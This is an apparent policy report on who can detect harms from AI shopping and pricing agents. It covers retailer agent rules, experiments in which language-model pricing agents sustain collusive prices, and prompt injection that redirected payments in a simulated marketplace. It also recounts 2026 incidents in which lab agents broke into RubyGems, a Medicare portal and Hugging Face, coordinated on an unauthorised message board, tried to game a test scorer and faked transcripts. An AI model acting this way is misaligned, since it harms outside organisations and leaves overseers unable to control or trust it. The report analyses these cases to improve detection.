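| Walmart | Admits selected agents, with purchase approvals | The customer may catch it at approval |
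| Gap and Coach | Agents may browse the catalogue but not buy | The agent cannot complete it |
| Best Buy | Customers are responsible for what their agents do | Does not prevent it; puts the loss on the customer |
| Shopify | Muse may complete purchases | Leaves prevention to other checks |

A retailer can let agents read its site without letting them buy from it. HeadTopics' *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German news summary, reports a comparison of how 79 large American retailers treat 24 agents in their robots.txt files. Gap explicitly allows eight of the agents and Coach allows seven, but neither lets agents complete a purchase. Sixteen of the 79 retailers allowed at least one agent by name in 2026, up from six in 2025 and one in 2024. Most still named none, but that doesn't necessarily mean they refuse agents.

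A rule like Gap's would deprive the phone-case seller of most of the benefit of a buying agent. Walmart's approach is closer to the approval gate a careful seller would set anyway, and is just as vulnerable to approval fatigue.

### Safety or exclusion?

Amazon argues that a company that buys from another business on a customer's behalf should do so openly and accept that business's decision whether to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which usually have an agreement with the restaurants. An agent that does not identify itself gives an unknown third party access to customers' accounts, where it can see their order history and handle payments. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, similarly identifies itself when it buys from other brands' websites and lets those brands opt out.

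Perplexity argues that people have a right to choose their own AI, and that Amazon wants to protect its adverts. The company said that agents "don't have eyeballs", in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and four partners, including Firefox's maker, Mozilla, filed a brief supporting Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed its own brief and welcomed the August ruling as a win for user control. It also pointed to independent journalism and research on how platforms work. Outsiders who study a marketplace's prices may need automated tools too, so a platform that can exclude agents could also exclude people who monitor it.

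Both companies have a stake in the answer. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and much of that depends on people looking at its pages. It also has its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping. In October, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that American customers who use the agent spend 50% more per order than those who don't, according to UA.News' *Amazon CEO says AI shopping agents are not yet more convenient*. Some of the gap may exist because keen shoppers are more likely to try the agent, but Amazon still has a reason to prefer its own agent to Meta's.

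Perplexity needs access to other companies' shops to make Comet worth using, and a label would have made the browser easy to block. Some of its customers distrust it too, and two Comet users sued in November 2026, claiming that the browser collected the addresses of sites they visited after they had switched collection off. The allegations reported in CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* remain unproven, but they describe the kind of risk to customers that Amazon had warned about.

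Amazon's security argument is sound in principle, because researchers have shown that a malicious web page could give commands to Comet, and an agent inside an Amazon account can spend money. However, Amazon has shown little evidence of harm. The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded, and Search Engine Journal notes that Amazon published nothing to support its claim that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials.

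Amazon's rules also go further than security requires. In its robots.txt file, Amazon disallows even agents that identify themselves, including one that Google uses for shopping. Jassy has indicated that Amazon could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms. A commission does not make an agent safer, although a contract could set security standards as well as a price. The evidence supports a right to demand identification and to block an agent with a known fault, but it gives much less support to a right to exclude every agent that competes with Amazon's own.

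These practices also make monitoring harder. If a marketplace blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to hide their agents' identities, and the marketplace then cannot tell which developer to contact when an agent goes wrong. Amazon needs identification to manage risk, but developers are unlikely to provide it unless doing so gives their agents access.

### A duty to monitor and the choice of agent

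A duty to monitor could make this conflict worse. A marketplace that had to pay for every loss involving an agent would tend to block too many agents. Refusing all outside agents would also protect its adverts and favour its own agent. Customers would lose their choice of agent, and regulators would find it hard to tell caution from self-interest. This could affect millions of people. Meta reported in October that more than 10 million people had set up Muse and that over a quarter of its users had shopped with it.

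A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could require marketplaces to scan listings, remove malicious ones, hold new suppliers' money and investigate complaints. A marketplace can do all of this whether its buyers are human, automated or a mixture, so a customer's choice of agent would not affect the marketplace's compliance. The duty would cover the part of the hijacked purchase that the marketplace knows best.

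A marketplace should still be able to suspend an agent at once if it sees that agent repeatedly fall for the same attack. To keep marketplaces from abusing this power, the law could require them to publish their conditions for agents, apply the same conditions to their own agents, and give reasons when they refuse a rival agent. An identified agent that met the conditions would then have a right to enter, which would give developers a reason to stop hiding their agents.

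This arrangement would have drawbacks. Small marketplaces can't test every agent that applies, and a large one could write conditions that only its own agent easily meets. Customers' preferred agents might also stop working during an attack. But suspending one agent for a week would still let the phone-case seller switch to another or order by hand, whereas banning all outside agents would let the seller automate only with the marketplace's own.

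## Who can notice harm that comes from many agents interacting?

A marketplace can suspend an agent that keeps falling for the same attack. That remedy fails when every agent does what its owner wants and the harm comes from how the agents affect one another. Four kinds of harm fit this description:

- In a *parallel price rise*, sellers' agents keep prices high by reacting to one another.
- A *cascading error* is one agent's mistake that other agents take as fact. An agent that orders 4,000 phone cases by mistake may empty a supplier's listing. Other sellers' agents read this as a surge in demand, so they order early and raise their prices.
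- *Congestion* occurs when many agents make the same reasonable choice at once. If 50 agents each order 400 cases from the cheapest supplier, which has 5,000, the supplier cannot fill orders for 15,000 of them.
- *Spreading manipulation* is deception that passes from agent to agent or takes in many at once. For example, hidden text might make an agent post a glowing review, which then persuades other agents to buy.

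Researchers have studied the parallel price rise most closely.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. The usual test market comes from Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 each, and both set a price in every round. In the version used by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, seller *i* then sells

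*qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ (1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25))*

The 1 in the second bracket represents shoppers who buy nothing. In the competitive benchmark, each seller chooses its best price given the other's, and each charges $1.47 and earns about $22.30 a round. In the monopoly benchmark, a single owner controls both sellers, and each charges $1.92 and earns $33.75 a round.

Suppose both charge the monopoly price, and one cuts its price to about $1.66. It earns about $41.20 in that round. The rival then drops to $1.47 for good, and the first seller has to follow. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. The cut pays only if

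*41.2 + 22.3 × δ/(1 − δ) > 33.75/(1 − δ)*

Cutting its price benefits a seller only when δ, the value today of a dollar earned in the next pricing period, is below about 0.39. For a seller that changes its prices daily, δ is close to 1, so it keeps its price high. The sellers can do this without communicating, but each must be able to notice when the other cuts its price.

Calvano and colleagues showed that software could learn to hold prices above the competitive level. Their agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price and updates it through trial and error. The agents earned roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. They responded to a price cut with several rounds of low prices, then gradually returned to the high price. However, they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so the result seemed remote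 from real shops.

### Experiments with language models

Fish and colleagues replaced Q-learning with GPT-4, which needed no special training. In each round, the model received up to 100 rounds of price and sales history, notes it had written for itself, and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or price wars, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

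The researchers tested two prompts, running 21 markets of 300 rounds with each. In one, they added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume, but the average price was still $1.69. In the other, they told the agent not to undermine profitability, which led to even higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level.

The agents' notes partly explain these prices. When the researchers reset a market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, that agent's price rose by about four cents on average.

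Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the second prompt. The average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the median was $1.72. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each priced above the competitive level in at least about 99% of rounds, though with only three to five runs per prompt. The small model Llama-3.1 8B instead sold below cost in most runs under one of the prompts.

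These tests mostly pair identical agents, which makes coordination easier. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the pairings in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed the "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
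| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning agent | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The result for three agents suggests that adding a competitor does not always lower prices.

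How a seller sets up its agent may matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. When two copies of Gemini 3 Flash set prices every round and saw the full history, including each other's prices, they kept prices high, and consumers received only 15% of the gains from trade. When the same model saw only a summary of its own results and revised its pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, consumers received 95%.

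Separate tests in a market like Calvano's suggest that the information the agents receive matters most. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, and so did summarising the history.

Neither change reliably solves the problem. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's prices worked out from its own sales that high prices were safe, because the other agent kept returning to a high price. The market price was lower than in a run with visible prices, but still far above the competitive level. Each test that mixed different kinds of language-model agents was run only once, so these tests show what can happen but not how often.

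The best-supported conclusion is that current models can sustain high prices without being asked to. The size of the effect in a real market is much less certain, because none of these simulated sellers had to manage stock, sell several products or win customers through search results.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best field evidence predates language-model agents. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices.

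Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In an early version of the paper, the estimated rise in two-station markets was 28%. If the software only helped each station judge its customers better, stations with no rivals should have benefited too. The pattern fits a reduction in competition, although the researchers had to infer which stations were using the software.

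### Who can notice the price rise?

The phone-case seller can look up its rivals' prices but can't see how they have set up their agents. It also has no reason to complain. Fish and colleagues point out that a seller might even ask the model in advance whether it would collude, receive an assurance that it wouldn't, and use the model in good faith.

The marketplace sees every seller's prices and hosts the wholesale listings, so it can check whether retail prices rose without a rise in costs. It could then measure how closely sellers follow one another's prices, as Fish and colleagues did for GPT-4. With the prompt that produced higher prices, an agent's price was about 10 cents lower after its rival's price had been $1 lower, compared with about 2 cents with the other prompt.

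Competitive sellers match price cuts too, so this measure can only identify markets that deserve a closer look. Average prices can also hide how sellers are setting them. Bichler and colleagues point out that the same average can come from a stable high price or from one seller holding its price high while another repeatedly undercuts it. They conclude that platforms and regulators need the price of each transaction over time.

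A marketplace could also experiment by delaying the feed of rivals' prices to agents in some randomly chosen product categories and seeing whether prices fall there. Agents that read the public pages would still see current prices, so the test would work best where most agents use the marketplace's API.

The laboratory's main evidence is the model's written reasoning, which is of limited use here. Fish and colleagues found only 239 mentions of a price war among 88,419 sentences in their agents' plans. A lawful, cautious seller might also write that it wants to avoid a price war. *Faithful yet Collusive* argues that monitoring a model's reasoning cannot detect collusion. The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) agrees and proposes testing how models behave in representative markets before allowing them to make market decisions.

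Testing agents is more promising than reading their reasoning, but Bichler and colleagues' results show that certifying the model alone would be of little use. The vendor chooses what the agent sees and how often it changes prices, so the vendor should test the finished product against copies of the product and against other kinds of agent.

The vendor could also try to prevent the problem, though a warning in the prompt is probably too weak. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning reduced high prices without ending them. Deducting expected legal damages from the agent's profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new competitor pushed them lower still. This was a low-budget study of one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which colluded less than GPT-4 to begin with.

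The result about damages still suggests a practical difficulty, because a pricing agent responds to the profits it observes, and those don't reflect a fine that its owner pays two years later. The seller or vendor would have to build the expected penalty into the agent's goal, and would do so only if they thought a penalty was likely.

### Marketplace rules that reward price cuts

A marketplace can make undercutting coordinated prices more profitable by changing which sellers shoppers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied rules for doing this, both in theory and in simulations with Q-learning agents. Under the simplest rule, the marketplace displays the cheapest sellers more prominently, so a seller that undercuts its rivals wins many more customers.

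In the simulations, the simple rule was not always enough, because the algorithms could take turns being the cheapest and share the profits over time. A stronger version also takes past behaviour into account. A seller that wins the prominent position by cutting its price has an advantage in keeping it as long as its price stays low. This makes turn-taking harder, and it led to low prices in the simulations. But it also means the marketplace treats sellers unequally, and a new seller with an equally good offer may struggle to get noticed.

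These rules suit the marketplace well because it can apply them without proving collusion or knowing which sellers use agents. Whether it wants to use them depends partly on how it earns money. The table applies two kinds of fee to the test market above, assuming the fees don't affect sellers' prices.

| Price charged by both sellers | Items sold per round | Sellers' joint profit before fees | Income from a 10% commission | Income from a flat fee of 15 cents |
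|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 94 | $44.60 | $13.90 | $14.10 |
| $1.79 (GPT-5.2 average) | 82 | $65.00 | $14.70 | $12.30 |
| $1.92 (monopoly) | 73 | $67.50 | $14.00 | $10.90 |

At $1.79, the marketplace earns about 6% more in commission than at the competitive price, even though shoppers buy 13% fewer items. A rule that restored competition would cost it money. If it charged a flat fee per item instead, it would lose income when prices rose and would have a reason to act.

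The comparison leaves out competition between marketplaces. A marketplace with high prices may lose shoppers to another site, and a growing one may accept lower commissions to attract them. A dominant marketplace faces less of this pressure, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the firm with the best view of prices will report a problem, or even look for one.

### What competition law asks of sellers and vendors

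Competition law puts its duties mainly on sellers and on any vendor that connects them. In the United States, sellers generally break the law if they agree on prices, but not if each independently decides to follow the others. Parallel price rises can therefore harm shoppers without anyone breaking the law.

The case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, shows where a vendor can become liable. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' confidential data when it sets rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old. The settlement would also require a court-appointed monitor and the removal of features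 that discouraged rent cuts.

Keppo and colleagues think their experiment supports the theory behind the case, because prices were only 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less access to its rival's history. Restricting access to rivals' data would help less with phone cases, because rivals' prices are already on public pages.

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids firms from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement that restrains trade. The law defines the term as a method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It also forbids coercing another business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent action for their case to proceed.

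For the phone-case sellers, the outcome depends on where they got their agents. If rivals subscribe to the same vendor's agent and it uses their data, both the vendor and the sellers have reason to check what it does. Sharing a vendor is not illegal in itself, because a court would have to find an agreement or coercion. If the rivals use agents from different vendors that only react to public prices, AB 325 probably doesn't apply, even though shoppers may pay the same high price.

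Sellers can't rely on ignorance where the law does apply. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A seller should at least be able to say what data its agent uses and whether competitors use the same product.

The law also limits how closely a vendor or laboratory can compare its customers' pricing strategies, because the comparison pools the kind of confidential information at issue in the RealPage case. The vendor or laboratory would need to keep that information out of its pricing product and away from its customers.

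### Manipulation and the race to reply first

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested how agents might buy from one another in a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents searched for businesses, messaged them and paid for an order. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customer agents with fake credentials, false claims of popularity or hidden instructions.

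Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, but when the customers' agents used GPT-4o or either of two small open models, prompt injection redirected all payments to the malicious businesses. A single attack can take money from every customer whose agent has the same weakness. Developers have since replaced these models, so the experiment is better evidence of how the harm spreads than of how often it would happen now.

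The agents also tended to accept the first reasonable offer they received, which gave a fast reply an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than that of a better offer. Accepting the first offer might be a sensible way for one customer to save time, but if every customer's agent does it, suppliers have more reason to invest in speed than in quality or price, and they may flood buyers with messages to be first. Each customer still receives a valid offer and never learns that a better one arrived shortly afterward.

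The marketplace has the timestamps and all the offers, so it can easily notice the pattern. It could remove the advantage of replying first by holding the offers briefly and delivering them together in random order. A vendor could do something similar by making its agent wait for several offers, but this would help only its own customers.

### When many agents share a model

A shared model can turn a small risk for each seller into a large one for the market. Suppose 100 sellers' agents each have a 1% chance of a serious pricing error on any day. If the errors are independent, the market averages one error a day, and the chance of ten or more in a day is less than one in ten million. If they all come from a fault that affects every copy of a shared model at once, the average is the same, but all 100 agents fail together about once every hundred days.

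The marketplace would notice the sudden change first but might mistake it for a reaction to news about demand. Only the laboratory could confirm that the agents share a model and withdraw a faulty update, but it would rely on the marketplace to notice the change. In the meantime, the marketplace could hold unusual orders and price changes for a few minutes, much as a stock exchange halts trading after a sharp price move.

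A cascading error is harder to trace because the later agents make no mistake of their own. The seller that ordered 4,000 cases knows its stock count was false but doesn't know that other agents reacted to its order. The marketplace can see which order came first and, if the seller reports the error quickly, can cancel that order before the supplier ships.

| Harm | What the deployer can notice | What the platform can notice | What the developers can notice |
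|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel price rise | Its own prices and rivals' public ones | Every price on its site | Shared settings or instructions among their customers |
| Cascading error | Its own bad order or false data | The order in which accounts reacted | The original fault, if it is in their software |
| Congestion | A late or unfilled order | Total demand on each supplier | Many agents making the same choice at once |
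| Spreading manipulation | Its own bad purchase | Copies of the text and complaints from many buyers | The same hidden text reaching many customers |

### When a regulator has to look across platforms

The marketplace sees the most in most of these cases, but it sees only its own site. Suppose sellers A and B compete on three marketplaces. A cuts its price on the first, and B's agent responds by cutting prices on the other two, where A earns most of its profit. A soon raises its price again. The first marketplace sees a brief discount, and the other two see a week of low prices with no obvious cause. Only someone with the records from all three can recognise this as punishment for a price cut.

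The marketplaces could pool their records, but they compete with each other, and exchanging detailed price data could itself harm competition. A regulator can collect the same data without giving any of them an advantage. This kind of collection made the German petrol study possible. German law requires petrol stations to report every price change to a unit of the competition authority, whichever company owns them and whatever software they use.

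Constant reporting for every product sold online would be expensive and expose a lot of commercial data. A regulator could start with markets where a few sellers use agents and margins have risen without a rise in costs. It would then need records from the vendors as well as the marketplaces. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging the model version, the prompt, the information the agent saw, the price it recommended and any human override.

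The number of sellers alone is a poor guide to where to look for harm. Keppo and colleagues found almost no price increase with five agents, but in one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, four agents charged the highest possible price from round 74 until the end.

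## Who noticed first in the incidents of 2026?

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into or misused the systems of at least three other organisations. One was RubyGems, the public registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language. Another was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The third was the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

OpenAI appears to have been running all of these agents itself, in training or testing, which made it the model developer, agent developer and deployer at once. The incidents therefore can't show how a vendor and a seller should split their duties, but they do show how long it can take to notice an agent's actions, trace them to its operator and tell the affected organisation.

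The delays in the table run from the start of the main activity to the day the affected organisation learned that OpenAI's agents were involved.

| Incident | Date of the action | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew | When the affected party learned of OpenAI's role | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June, mostly 11 and 12 May | RubyGems and its security contractor, by 11 May | Unknown; it confirmed a role in September | By 11 September, from outside researchers (123 days) | RubyGems, partly, by closing sign-ups |
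| Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September, by email (83 days) | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI ended the tests |

### RubyGems

The flood of packages would have been hard for RubyGems to miss. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, an account by the registry's security contractor, Mend, reports that Mend's software flagged more than 120 malicious packages on 11 May. Within 24 hours, thousands of accounts had uploaded tens of thousands more. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days, which also kept out legitimate new users.

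RubyGems knew which accounts had uploaded the packages but not who controlled them. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* quotes a board member of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the registry, calling the uploads a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". RubyGems closed sign-ups, but according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*, the agents published another 88 packages after registration reopened, the last on 18 June.

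The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, traced the packages to OpenAI four months later. Hundreds of them had "oai" in their name or author field, and the code looked machine-written. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as a group of agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the shared files the most convincing evidence.

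OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved, but not how much of the flood they caused. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, it said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and "retrieve public information" for harmless tasks. The researchers attributed just over 2,000 packages to the agents, far fewer than Mend's total. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating on 15 September.

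The researchers also found that on 12 May agents tried to steal the keys that users need to publish packages. Ruby Central found no evidence that anyone had succeeded, but the researchers could not rule it out entirely, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The attempt relied on a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July. If someone at OpenAI had read the agents' logs in May and told RubyGems what they found, RubyGems could have fixed the flaw about ten weeks sooner.

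### The Medicare portal

The Medicare agent caused no disruption, and Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice it. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the government released to parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed.

The agent retrieved public and non-public data early on 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach during a review of billions of past training and testing runs. The team emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips on 10 September. Staff there found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

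News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine.

OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Some checking was necessary, because a review of that size probably turns up many false leads. But OpenAI could have named the portal and the date while it kept checking. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without mentioning the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

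OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or login credentials. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* lists credentials among the data retrieved, but takes this from another website. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, is helping to investigate, so the government does not have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

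### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how it and Hugging Face discovered they were investigating the same attack. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and the files contained login credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two after finding that an attacker had taken them, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

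OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before this:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
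- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The second alert came two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring tool had worked, but the staff who investigated its alert did not treat the activity as a reason to stop. After the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how important the message board was. In hindsight, OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, the two weeks' warning it had in June was not enough to prevent the breach.

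Outside researchers checked part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the three researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

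OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. The test operator could act on the investigators' explanation by changing the scorer, while hiding the answers better would not have solved the problem.

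The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. The warnings in May, June and early July came before it, so OpenAI's own report remains the main evidence for the most damaging part of the story.

The records may also be unreliable. noze reports that agents had faked 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to mislead the automated graders but says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with logs the agent can't write to, including those of the platform it acted on.

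### Breaches in other companies' tests

OpenAI's rivals disclosed similar breaches in September. According to Mynavi News, Google admitted on 18 September that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May. The public therefore learned of these breaches 110 to 140 days after they happened, though Google may have told the companies sooner. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a system during an evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic revealed a fourth incident in which its agents had accessed outside systems without permission.

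When a laboratory hires another firm to run such a test, that firm may control the agent's computer and tools while the laboratory holds the model's logs. An affected company would then have to find two operators instead of one.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Not all of them affected outsiders, but they suggest that the three OpenAI cases were not isolated.

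### What each side knew

| Incident | What the affected organisation knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | From 11 May: the packages and accounts involved, but not who controlled them | It had given the agents their tasks, but when it first connected them to RubyGems is unknown |
| Medicare portal | Nothing until 11 September | By 12 August: the portal, the flaw and the kinds of file the agent had read |
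| Hugging Face | By 16 July: that an attacker had entered its systems, but not the attacker's purpose | From late May: that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but not until 20 July that they had attacked Hugging Face |

In two of the three incidents, the affected organisation noticed first, and both times the agents had done something conspicuous. In the third, the Medicare agent read some files and left a small test file behind, and Services Australia noticed nothing for 83 days. OpenAI found this breach only because Hugging Face's discovery prompted it to review its old logs. Breaches that nobody has noticed can't appear in the table, so detection is probably worse than the table suggests.

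In the phone-case marketplace, a flood of orders from a faulty agent would resemble the RubyGems incident, and the marketplace would notice it within hours. A single hijacked purchase would be closer to the Medicare breach, because it would look like an ordinary order until someone read the agent's log or the buyer complained.

Even a platform that notices an attack may not be able to work out its purpose. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He had worked out from its behaviour that it was exploring what it could do. OpenAI had the test instructions and the agents' written reasoning, which explained why they were there.

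A cloud host may know even less. During the attack, the agents also used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal confirmed that the agents had not breached its platform or the barriers between its customers. Those barriers protect Modal and its other customers, but they don't stop someone from using one customer's machine to attack another company.

OpenAI was far better placed to trace these agents than most developers would be, because it held the model logs, the tool calls and the original tasks. Even so, OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach. If the agent had belonged to a vendor's customer, those records would have been split among two or three companies, and tracing the agent would probably have taken longer.

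### Commercially deployed agents

Agents sold to customers should cause fewer incidents of this kind. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A separate automated reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and they don't show how quickly a company would notice the remaining attacks.

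By contrast, Srikumar and Nguyen report that a data exposure inside Meta in March lasted two hours. Meta ran the agent and held the data, so it had no outside operator to find and could investigate with its own records. A single case proves little, but the gap between two hours and 83 days suggests that much of the delay comes from having to trace and report a problem between organisations.

### What the companies changed

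OpenAI ended the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack. It is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to its training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts now page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the staff who are paged to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

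This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when responders confirmed that the activity was real but the test continued. It will help only if OpenAI classes such activity as serious enough to page someone. The company is also building a tool to stop every run of a given test or agent at once, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The plan is much weaker on notifying victims. In it, OpenAI promises to clarify who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline. OpenAI published the plan on 26 August, two weeks after documenting the Medicare breach and two weeks before telling Services Australia. A deadline of a few days for a preliminary warning would have been easy for OpenAI to meet and would have given the agency several more weeks to fix the flaw.

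METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and examine their training data. Its own investigation is a good argument for this, because METR used the same company's records and reached a different conclusion about the agents' motive. Independent investigators should also choose the period they examine, so that a developer can't leave warnings it missed out of the review.

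The Australian government set up a taskforce on 25 September to find out, among other things, why nobody had detected the intrusion. By December the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. The released emails suggest that handling security warnings faster would be a simpler improvement, since Services Australia checked its mailbox for them only once a day and then took another eight days to inform the prime minister's office.

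## How can one party learn what another has seen?

After a hijacked purchase, the order, the seller's instruction and the text the model read are in different companies' records. Anyone who compared these records would soon see that the agent switched suppliers just after it read a malicious listing. Usually nobody can compare them, because they share no reference number and the companies have no agreed way to request them from each other.

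### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways for one party to learn what another has seen. The paper uses "deployer" to mean the firm that runs an agent and serves it to users, which is the vendor in the marketplace example.

An *agent identifier* is a label on some of an agent's outputs. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions and operator. If each order carried such a label, the marketplace would at least know which vendor to contact.

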